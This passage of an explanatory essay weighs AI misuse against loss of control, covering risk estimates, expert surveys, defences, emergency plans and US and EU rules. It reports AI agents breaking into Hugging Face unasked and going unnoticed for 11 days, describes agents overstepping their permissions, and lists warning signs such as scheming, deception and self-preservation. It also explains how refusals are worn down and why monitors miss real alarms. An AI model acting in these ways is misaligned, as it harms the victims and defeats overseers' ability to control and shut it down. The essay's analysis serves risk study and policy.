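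| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may make people more careful first |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain the systems, even after so much damage |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future that the AI systems create may turn out to be good |

Multiplied together, these give

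0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He knew the problems with long chains. To check whether the number of steps had affected the result, he also wrote a version with only three. Their probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again give about 5%, but this is only weak reassurance because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions. He warned that people judging a later step may find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For instance, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

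The result is very sensitive to the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also had more general doubts, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

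His calculation is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Developers now compete to sell agents, so the second step looks close to certain, and AI's progress at hacking has made the first much more likely. If both are certain, the other four numbers give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

A reader who thinks this is far too high has to say which of the remaining numbers is wrong. Most of the disagreement will be about the third and the fifth, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could recover after a very damaging failure.

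Unlike most estimates, Carlsmith's covers only loss of control. He left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so nobody can use his figure to show that loss of control is more likely than misuse.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Toby Walsh's objection that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with power applies to the fifth step. In his CNA commentary, he calls obstacles such as planning permission and lawsuits "friction". He compares the real spread of data centres, which people are increasingly resisting, to the imaginary AI that covers the Earth in paperclip factories.

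Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, give an example that supports him, though they use it to make a different point: a single gallon of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed". People have known about anthrax since ancient times, and states have made weapons from it, but it has not ended humanity. Nobody can get a lethal dose into the lungs of everyone on Earth, and knowing how much is lethal doesn't help with that.

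People who disagree with Walsh often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power depends on language, technology and large groups as well as individual brains. Humans also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees did not shape how humans evolved.

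But an AI system, unlike a human alone in a forest, would have access to everything people have written and could work with thousands of copies of itself. Carlsmith also avoids part of Walsh's objection by defining the dangerous systems as ones that are very good at tasks that bring power, such as persuasion and military strategy. And an AI system may not have to seize power. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, says in L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), "We are handing over more and more power to it," referring to decisions in the economy and in war.

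Walsh is right that intelligence alone isn't enough, and his objection makes a sudden takeover by a newly built system much harder to believe. It is a weaker objection to a slow takeover, in which people themselves remove the obstacles to save money. It doesn't make misuse less plausible, because a government that uses AI to oppress its citizens already has the police, the army and the power to approve its own projects.

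### Who believes what

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a personal judgement that he posted on X, not the result of a calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

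Amodei puts the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which relies on a list in Wikipedia, says his figure includes intentional misuse. If so, the figure doesn't show which of the two dangers he considers more likely.

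SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high. Palisade Research, the non-profit that conducted the interviews, concedes that they aren't representative. It found the interviewees through its own contacts, and many of the interviewees work on safety.

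Surveys reach a wider group. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest one by the research group AI Impacts, which collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Again, the question was about AI in general, so a researcher who feared terrorists using AI and one who feared a rogue AI could both have answered 10%.

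*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does separate the causes. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025 the experts estimated the chance that each type of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both if governments and companies carry on as before and if they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

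| Risk | If people carry on as before | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| AI systems have dangerous capabilities, whoever or whatever uses them | 21.5% | 12% |

The figure for misuse is only slightly higher than the one for misalignment. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so different people produced the two figures. The definition of a catastrophe probably favours misuse. It included more than $100 billion in financial losses as well as a million deaths, and a large cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anyone.

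Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller and more recent survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Here too, most thought the main risks came from how people might use AI and from the effects of its spread on society. But 30.4% considered it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% considered it somewhat plausible, so many of the researchers must take both dangers seriously.

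AI models tend to give the opposite answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models. Their median estimate of the risk was 10.0%, and almost all of them named loss of control as the most likely cause. This agreement may reflect their training data, since language models learn from what people write, and people have often written "10%" next to "AI" and "extinction".

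### Specialists and forecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In a forecasting tournament, their estimates of existential risk from AI were roughly a tenth of those of specialists. The specialists know more about AI, but many of them chose their field because the danger worried them. The superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two, usually about kinds of events that had happened before.

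Some of the largest gaps between estimates come from different definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares its Delphi experts' estimate of 21% with forecasting tournaments that gave only 0.01–0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. However, one of the tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if both groups answered the same question.

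### What the numbers are worth

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction the way they can check a weather forecast. A forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain hundreds of times, so anyone can see whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. An extinction estimate still describes how worried someone is more precisely than a word like "significant" does, and Carlsmith gives this as his main reason for using numbers.

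Small changes in the question can change the answers a lot. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers put the chance at 50% by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two milestones sound almost the same, and AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers were 56 years apart.

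Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard on AI existential risk. Before the talk, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. People who attend such a talk are probably more worried than most, but the wording also differed slightly and AI had improved between the two surveys.

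*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no date with their estimates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts Hinton's estimate at 50%, five times the figure he gave the BBC. He may have changed his mind, or he may think most of the danger comes after the next ten years.

So the surveys are good evidence that fear of an AI catastrophe is common among people who work on AI, but poor evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 1%. They are even poorer evidence about whether misuse or loss of control is the more likely cause, because few of them included that question.

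### Are people the main danger?

Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks people are more dangerous than AI. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he gives two reasons for not expecting AI to exterminate humanity. He believes an AI powerful enough to threaten everyone would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If it did attack, people could fight back with many tools, including similarly powerful AI systems on their side. He thinks it much more likely that people will train AI systems for destructive missions and send them against other people. The Cybernews survey suggests that many AI researchers have similar priorities.

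His first reason is the weaker one. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to discover that it ought to win. Intelligent humans have also committed atrocities. An AI system might come to value people, but that would depend on its training, not just its intelligence.

Defending ourselves with other AI systems is more promising. It would work best if those systems didn't share the attacker's faults, which is uncertain when developers train their models in similar ways. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents joined the attack, although a few tried to restrain the others.

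Franzen's main point still holds despite these objections, because it doesn't depend on what goals AI systems will have. Some people already want to hurt others, and AI makes them more capable. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, makes a related comparison in Broad and Metz's article. He says "the worry is the virus" when choosing between an AI and a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions.

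People may feel differently about the two dangers partly because one is more familiar. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, which is why flying seems more dangerous than driving. People may therefore be exaggerating the danger of a rogue AI, but they may equally have become too relaxed about hackers and germs.

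### Can people recover?

Those who worry more about loss of control often accept that misuse is more likely, but think the harm it can do is limited. After an attack, the survivors can arrest the attacker, repair the network or develop a vaccine. Most attackers also have reasons to limit the damage.

Carlsmith explains why loss of control might be different. Radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking AI system would work against every attempt to stop it, and if it were more capable than the people trying, each attempt might fail.

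This is a good reason to think the worst case of loss of control is worse than the typical case of misuse. But some misuse could be just as hard to undo. RAND couldn't rule out that engineered diseases might kill everyone, and a dictator with an obedient robot army might never face a successful revolt. Loss of control may also stop short of its worst case. Carlsmith thinks people may contain a series of increasingly serious AI failures, and change their laws and products after each one. He notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to use much less nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans even though it might be possible.

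### A small chance of an enormous loss

One way to compare a likely harm with a much larger but less likely one is to multiply the probability of each by the number of deaths. The result is the expected loss, or the average number of deaths if the same situation could be repeated many times. Suppose that misuse has a 1% chance of killing a million people and that loss of control has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. (Apart from the world's population, the numbers are invented.) The expected losses are

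0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths from misuse, and

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 deaths from loss of control.

Loss of control comes out 800 times worse, although it is ten times less likely. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same reasoning when he writes that mathematicians would save over eight million lives in expectation if they could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%. He doesn't claim to know how large the risk is, and says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he doesn't know how worried he should be.

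The 0.1% is the weak point, because there are no past cases of a loss of control that killed everyone. An estimate for misuse can at least start from past epidemics and attacks, which give some idea of how often people try to kill on a large scale and how often they succeed. If the probability of a loss of control that kills everyone were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss would be 8,000 deaths, and misuse would be the greater danger. The two are equal at one in 800,000. With Hubinger's 10%, the expected loss would be 800 million deaths.

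The calculation also assumes that loss of control would kill everyone. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, who is frustrated by the whole debate, breaks risk down into three parts:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Here the hazard is the chance of the dangerous event, the exposure is what could be lost, and the vulnerability is how much of it the event would destroy. He complains that people who warn about extinction name "AI" as the hazard without saying precisely what they mean. His formula also includes vulnerability, which the example leaves out. If losing control of AI exposed all eight billion people but killed only 1% of them, the expected loss would fall from 8 million deaths to 80,000.

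The figure for misuse also leaves out anything worse than a million deaths. A one-in-10,000 chance that someone uses AI to kill everyone would add 800,000 deaths to the expected loss from misuse, 80 times the original figure. So the comparison depends almost entirely on two very small probabilities, one for each danger, and nobody has good evidence for either.

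## Do the two need different responses?

Governments and companies have to prepare for misuse and loss of control without knowing which is the greater danger, so defences that work against both are especially useful. For example, either one could lead to a break-in, and much of the response would be the same.

Suppose an AI agent gets into a parcel company's network and copies its customers' names and addresses. In one version, a criminal sent the agent to steal data for ransom. In the other, a market-research firm asked its agent to estimate how many parcels the company delivers, and the agent broke in to find the exact figure. The research firm's case is only an unauthorised action, but it would become loss of control if nobody could stop the agent without unacceptable harm or expense.

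| Stage | A criminal ordered it | The agent began it unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The developer refuses the request or turns the criminal away as a customer | The developer trains the agent to respect limits, and the research firm restricts what it can do |
| Detection | The parcel company's alarms go off, and the developer may notice suspicious requests | The parcel company's alarms go off, but the developer has only the agent's behaviour to go by |
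| Stopping it | The parcel company locks the agent out, and the developer closes the account | The parcel company locks the agent out, and the research firm or the developer switches it off |
| Finding who is responsible | The police look for someone who is hiding | The research firm isn't hiding, but it may not know what its agent did |
| Punishment | The criminal may go to prison | The research firm or the developer may have to pay, if it was careless |
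| Repair | The parcel company fixes the flaw and replaces its passwords | The parcel company does the same, and the developer also has to fix the model |

The parcel company has nearly the same job in both versions, and can do most of it before it knows the cause. The developer's job differs much more. The criminal made a request the developer could have refused, but the research firm's request was harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests would have let it through.

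The danger that remains afterwards is also different. A criminal who loses one account can open another, but an arrest usually ends the danger. The research firm's agent runs on a model that thousands of other firms may be using for similar work. If the agent broke in once, other copies of the model may do the same, so the developer has to check them all and perhaps withdraw the model.

### Defences against people

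Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also use filters that check what goes in and comes out. These stop casual users more easily than persistent ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to trick it. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be

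1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer who sees 19 refused requests from one customer can close the account. Refusals therefore work better when the developer also knows who its customers are. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the least restricted versions of their best models for people they have vetted. But checking customers doesn't stop someone who uses a real customer's stolen keys.

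Other defences don't involve the AI company. A firm that sells made-to-order DNA can check the order and the customer. These checks work whether the buyer is a terrorist or an honest scientist whom an AI system has deceived. Software companies can repair flaws before anyone exploits them, and the police can arrest people, which also discourages others from trying.

### Defences against AI systems

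If nobody made a harmful request, the developer has to rely on alignment training, which is meant to give a model the goals its developer intends. Researchers can't yet confirm that this training has worked, because a model may behave well only during tests. The other defences therefore have to work even if the training has failed.

The simplest response is to limit what an agent has permission to do. The research firm's agent needed to read public websites, but it didn't need to run programs that look for weaknesses in other people's computers. The difficulty is commercial, since an agent with fewer permissions is less useful, and someone in a hurry will be tempted to grant them all.

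Monitoring can catch what the permissions allow by mistake, but overstepping is rare, so false alarms easily outnumber real ones. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and overstep in 100 of them. The monitoring software catches 95 of those 100 but also raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless tasks, or about 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

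Staff who find nothing wrong behind 99 of every 100 alarms will start to dismiss them. If the software raised false alarms on only 0.01% of harmless tasks, about half the alarms would be real. The same arithmetic applies to monitoring customers for misuse.

Finally, people have to be able to switch the system off, and they have to know when there is a reason to. OpenAI could switch off its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, but it took 11 days to notice them.

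### Plans for an emergency

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology proposed watching for loss of control the way intelligence agencies watch for an attack, by agreeing on the warning signs in advance. It lists seven:

- Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to be aligned.
- Manipulation means picking out vulnerable people and exploiting them.
- Deception means causing people to believe false things.
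- Self-preserving behaviour means avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining access, data or help beyond what people have allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation means skilfully pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, like the agent that went to the coin's old place.
- Drift means that a model's good behaviour gradually wears off while people are using it.

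The warning levels run from 0, where nobody has seen any of these signs, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research. Level 4 covers widespread incidents in ordinary use, three or more signs in a single case, concealment and measurable harm.

The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place on this scale. It showed several signs at once and did real damage, which fits Level 4, but it began in a test rather than in ordinary use. The signs also don't rule out misuse, because a criminal can tell an agent to lie, hide and collect passwords.

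Gruetzemacher plans for what happens after detection. Responders first contain the system by stopping it from operating freely, then remove the threat before lifting the restrictions. If they skip the removal, a surviving copy could cause the same problem again. To contain the system, they can target the data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots that an AI system needs to run.

The measures depend on how severe the incident is. In the mildest class, responders isolate particular computers. In the worst, they may shut down power supplies and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. A hostile system adapts to what responders do, so Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise each escalation deliberately. For accidents, he prefers automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes, because an accident should stop once the connection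 behind it is broken. Circuit-breakers suit trading programs that trigger one another, but not gradual disempowerment, which he also counts as an accident, because a country that has forgotten how to run its hospitals without AI can't solve that problem by disconnecting the AI.

Deciding to shut down a network is hard because the evidence will be incomplete. A shutdown reduces the expected loss if

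*p* > *C* / *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the AI system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, *C* is the cost of the shutdown and *L* is the cost of the disaster. Suppose that a shutdown would cost $50 billion and prevent a $5 trillion disaster. It would be worth ordering if the chance of disaster were above 1%. If hospitals and food suppliers had prepared, so that the shutdown cost only $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and the government could act on weaker evidence. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

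This is why Gruetzemacher wants governments to spend money on food supplies, medicines and spare power capacity now. He thinks this is politically easier than slowing AI down, and the spending would also help after a storm or a criminal attack. He also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI system that was considering a takeover. Deterrence seems less certain, because such a system might wait and hide for longer.

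### What helps with both

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, divides the responses in much the same way. He writes that preventing misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while preventing loss of control depends on careful training, how well people can look inside a model, and whether developers will hold the model back when something looks wrong. But several of the measures he supports would help with both.

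Tests before release can show that a model is able to break into networks, which matters whether a criminal or the model itself chooses the target. These tests measure that ability better than they predict what the model will do unasked.

Strong security for a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also helps against both misuse and loss of control, because it makes the weights harder for people to steal and harder for the model to copy elsewhere.

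Incident reports let other companies look for the same fault or attacker. An outside evaluator can check what a company says about itself, which is useful when the company is under pressure to release a product. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. In November METR reported that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

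Slower development gives everyone more time, which helps only if they use it. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He gives no breakdown, so most of these could have been minor. Amodei announced a delay and writes that a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, although Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) describes Anthropic as halting development of its most advanced models.

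Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down from 90 to 85 km/h. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous point. On that assumption, Anthropic's waiting periods would add

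6 × 14 = 84 days,

while the ones Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540. Even these figures are upper limits, because people and older models can carry on with the research while the new model waits. Häggström is right that 84 days is very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. For misuse, though, a few weeks could matter, since a software company can repair a lot of flaws in that time.

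### Where the defences conflict

Some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. When a developer publishes a model's weights, hospitals and small companies can use the model to find flaws in their own systems without asking anyone. Hugging Face needed such a model to investigate the July break-in because commercial models refused to help. But criminals can also download a published model, and nobody can ban them or switch off their copies. Outside researchers can study the model for signs of misalignment, but if they find something alarming, the developer can't withdraw the model.

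Keeping the best models inside a few companies gives the authorities far fewer companies to watch, and each company can check its customers. But the people who run those companies would then have models that nobody else has, which is one of the conditions that would make a coup with obedient AI easier.

Preventing misuse and preventing loss of control also conflict over how obedient a model should be. A model that follows every order is easy to correct but also easy to misuse. One that acts on its own judgement might refuse to help a criminal, but it might also refuse a correction from its developer. Developers can ease this conflict by treating orders to stop differently from orders to act. The model can refuse a harmful task but should never resist being switched off. Most criminals gain nothing by telling a model to stop, but who can give that order still matters, because a burglar would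 benefit from switching off an AI guard.

### Should the defences be inside the model?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for harm. A request usually doesn't show what the answer will be used for. A request for a persuasive email to a company's customers looks the same whether it comes from the marketing department or from a thief who wants the customers' passwords. An email provider has more information than the model because it can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead.

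They would therefore strengthen email filters, browsers and other software, and they would rather make society more resilient than restrict who has AI. They worry that if only a few companies have advanced AI, a failure at one of them could affect everyone. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and expect people to keep AI systems in check with the kinds of limits and fail-safes engineers already use for other machines.

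Their argument is strong for fraud and most hacking. Attackers try constantly, so defenders learn from many attacks, and a single success rarely does irreparable damage. The argument also fits the parcel company, which needs good security no matter who is trying to get in.

It is weaker for a weapon that could start a pandemic, because one success would be enough. DNA screening is a defence outside the model, but it doesn't cover people who already have the material or can make it themselves. Outside defences also take time to build. If models find flaws faster than companies can repair them, a few months of refusals and restricted access could help, even though determined attackers will eventually get round them.

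Weak outside defences and the model's own training both seem to have contributed to the July break-in, which is a reason to use both kinds of defence against AI systems that act unasked. Combining them also helps against misuse. If a model refuses nine in ten attempts and an outside check catches nine in ten of the rest, 1% get through, provided the trick that fools the model doesn't also fool the check.

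### What the rules say in December 2026

The main rules and proposals treat the two dangers very differently.

| Rule | Misuse | Loss of control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk | The same | The Act is in force; the code is voluntary |
| EU ban on fake intimate images | Bans AI systems that make them without consent, or that make child abuse material | Nothing | In force since 2 December |
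| White House accord | Auditors assess a company's safety | The same | Signed in September; voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The government could order a shutdown of a dangerous system | The same, and this was the reason for the bill | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Would ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons | Would ban superintelligence and models that try to escape oversight | Not passed |

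Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mostly misuse. Companies must also say who is responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which means checking that the rest works. These roles are the same for misuse and loss of control.

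The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

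Developers make a similar division in their frameworks. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, names only two risks in its framework, loss of control and misuse. Rules such as OpenAI's Critical level for hacking and Anthropic's CB-2 level for new weapons can be strict, but the companies that write them can change them. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu said AI companies had no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their systems, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would create that duty. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, as Congressman Ted Lieu's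 *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model would therefore apparently not be covered at first. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order would cost them up to $20 million a day.

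The bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others, but most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI could also already shut the agents down.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think-tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a break-in. He also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. His doubt about speed is reasonable, because the agents at Hugging Face spread through several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. But a legal duty to keep an off switch would help a company that noticed the problem itself.

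Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. Their September bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The threat of prison could deter the executives who decide whether to build such a system.

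Sanders and Casar's bill covers both dangers. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill would ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, as well as models that try to escape oversight or deceive people. Testers could check whether a model can help design weapons, though a strict reading of that clause might ban models already on sale. It may be harder to check whether a model tends to deceive people or try to escape oversight, because a deceptive model might also deceive the testers.

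Sanders plans to introduce the bill again in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. They will have 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is less than the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto from President Trump, who opposes rules that could slow the industry. Members of Congress also haven't agreed on what a law should contain, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). A less drastic bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk, but one of its sponsors is still rewriting it.

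### Why misuse gets firmer rules

For now, the rules on misuse are firmer than those on loss of control. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons were crimes long before anyone could use AI for them. The newest European ban shows how precise such a rule can be. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a company breaks the ban by selling a system meant to make fake intimate images of real people without their consent. A company also breaks it if its system lacks adequate safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, and can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without much modification. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

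Lawmakers could write this rule because they knew what they wanted to forbid. Victims can complain, and a regulator can test the system by asking it for such an image. Nobody can test for loss of control that way. The European rules therefore require developers to follow a procedure of looking for the risk, reducing it and recording what they did. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of turnover in the original law, less than half as much.

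A procedure can still be strict. Regulators can refuse a nuclear reactor a licence before it has an accident, and Sanders and Casar want the same kind of approval for advanced AI. But reactor inspectors can measure how close a reactor is to danger. AI inspectors can measure how well a model hacks, but they can't yet reliably measure whether it would resist being switched off, so a licence would depend heavily on their judgement.
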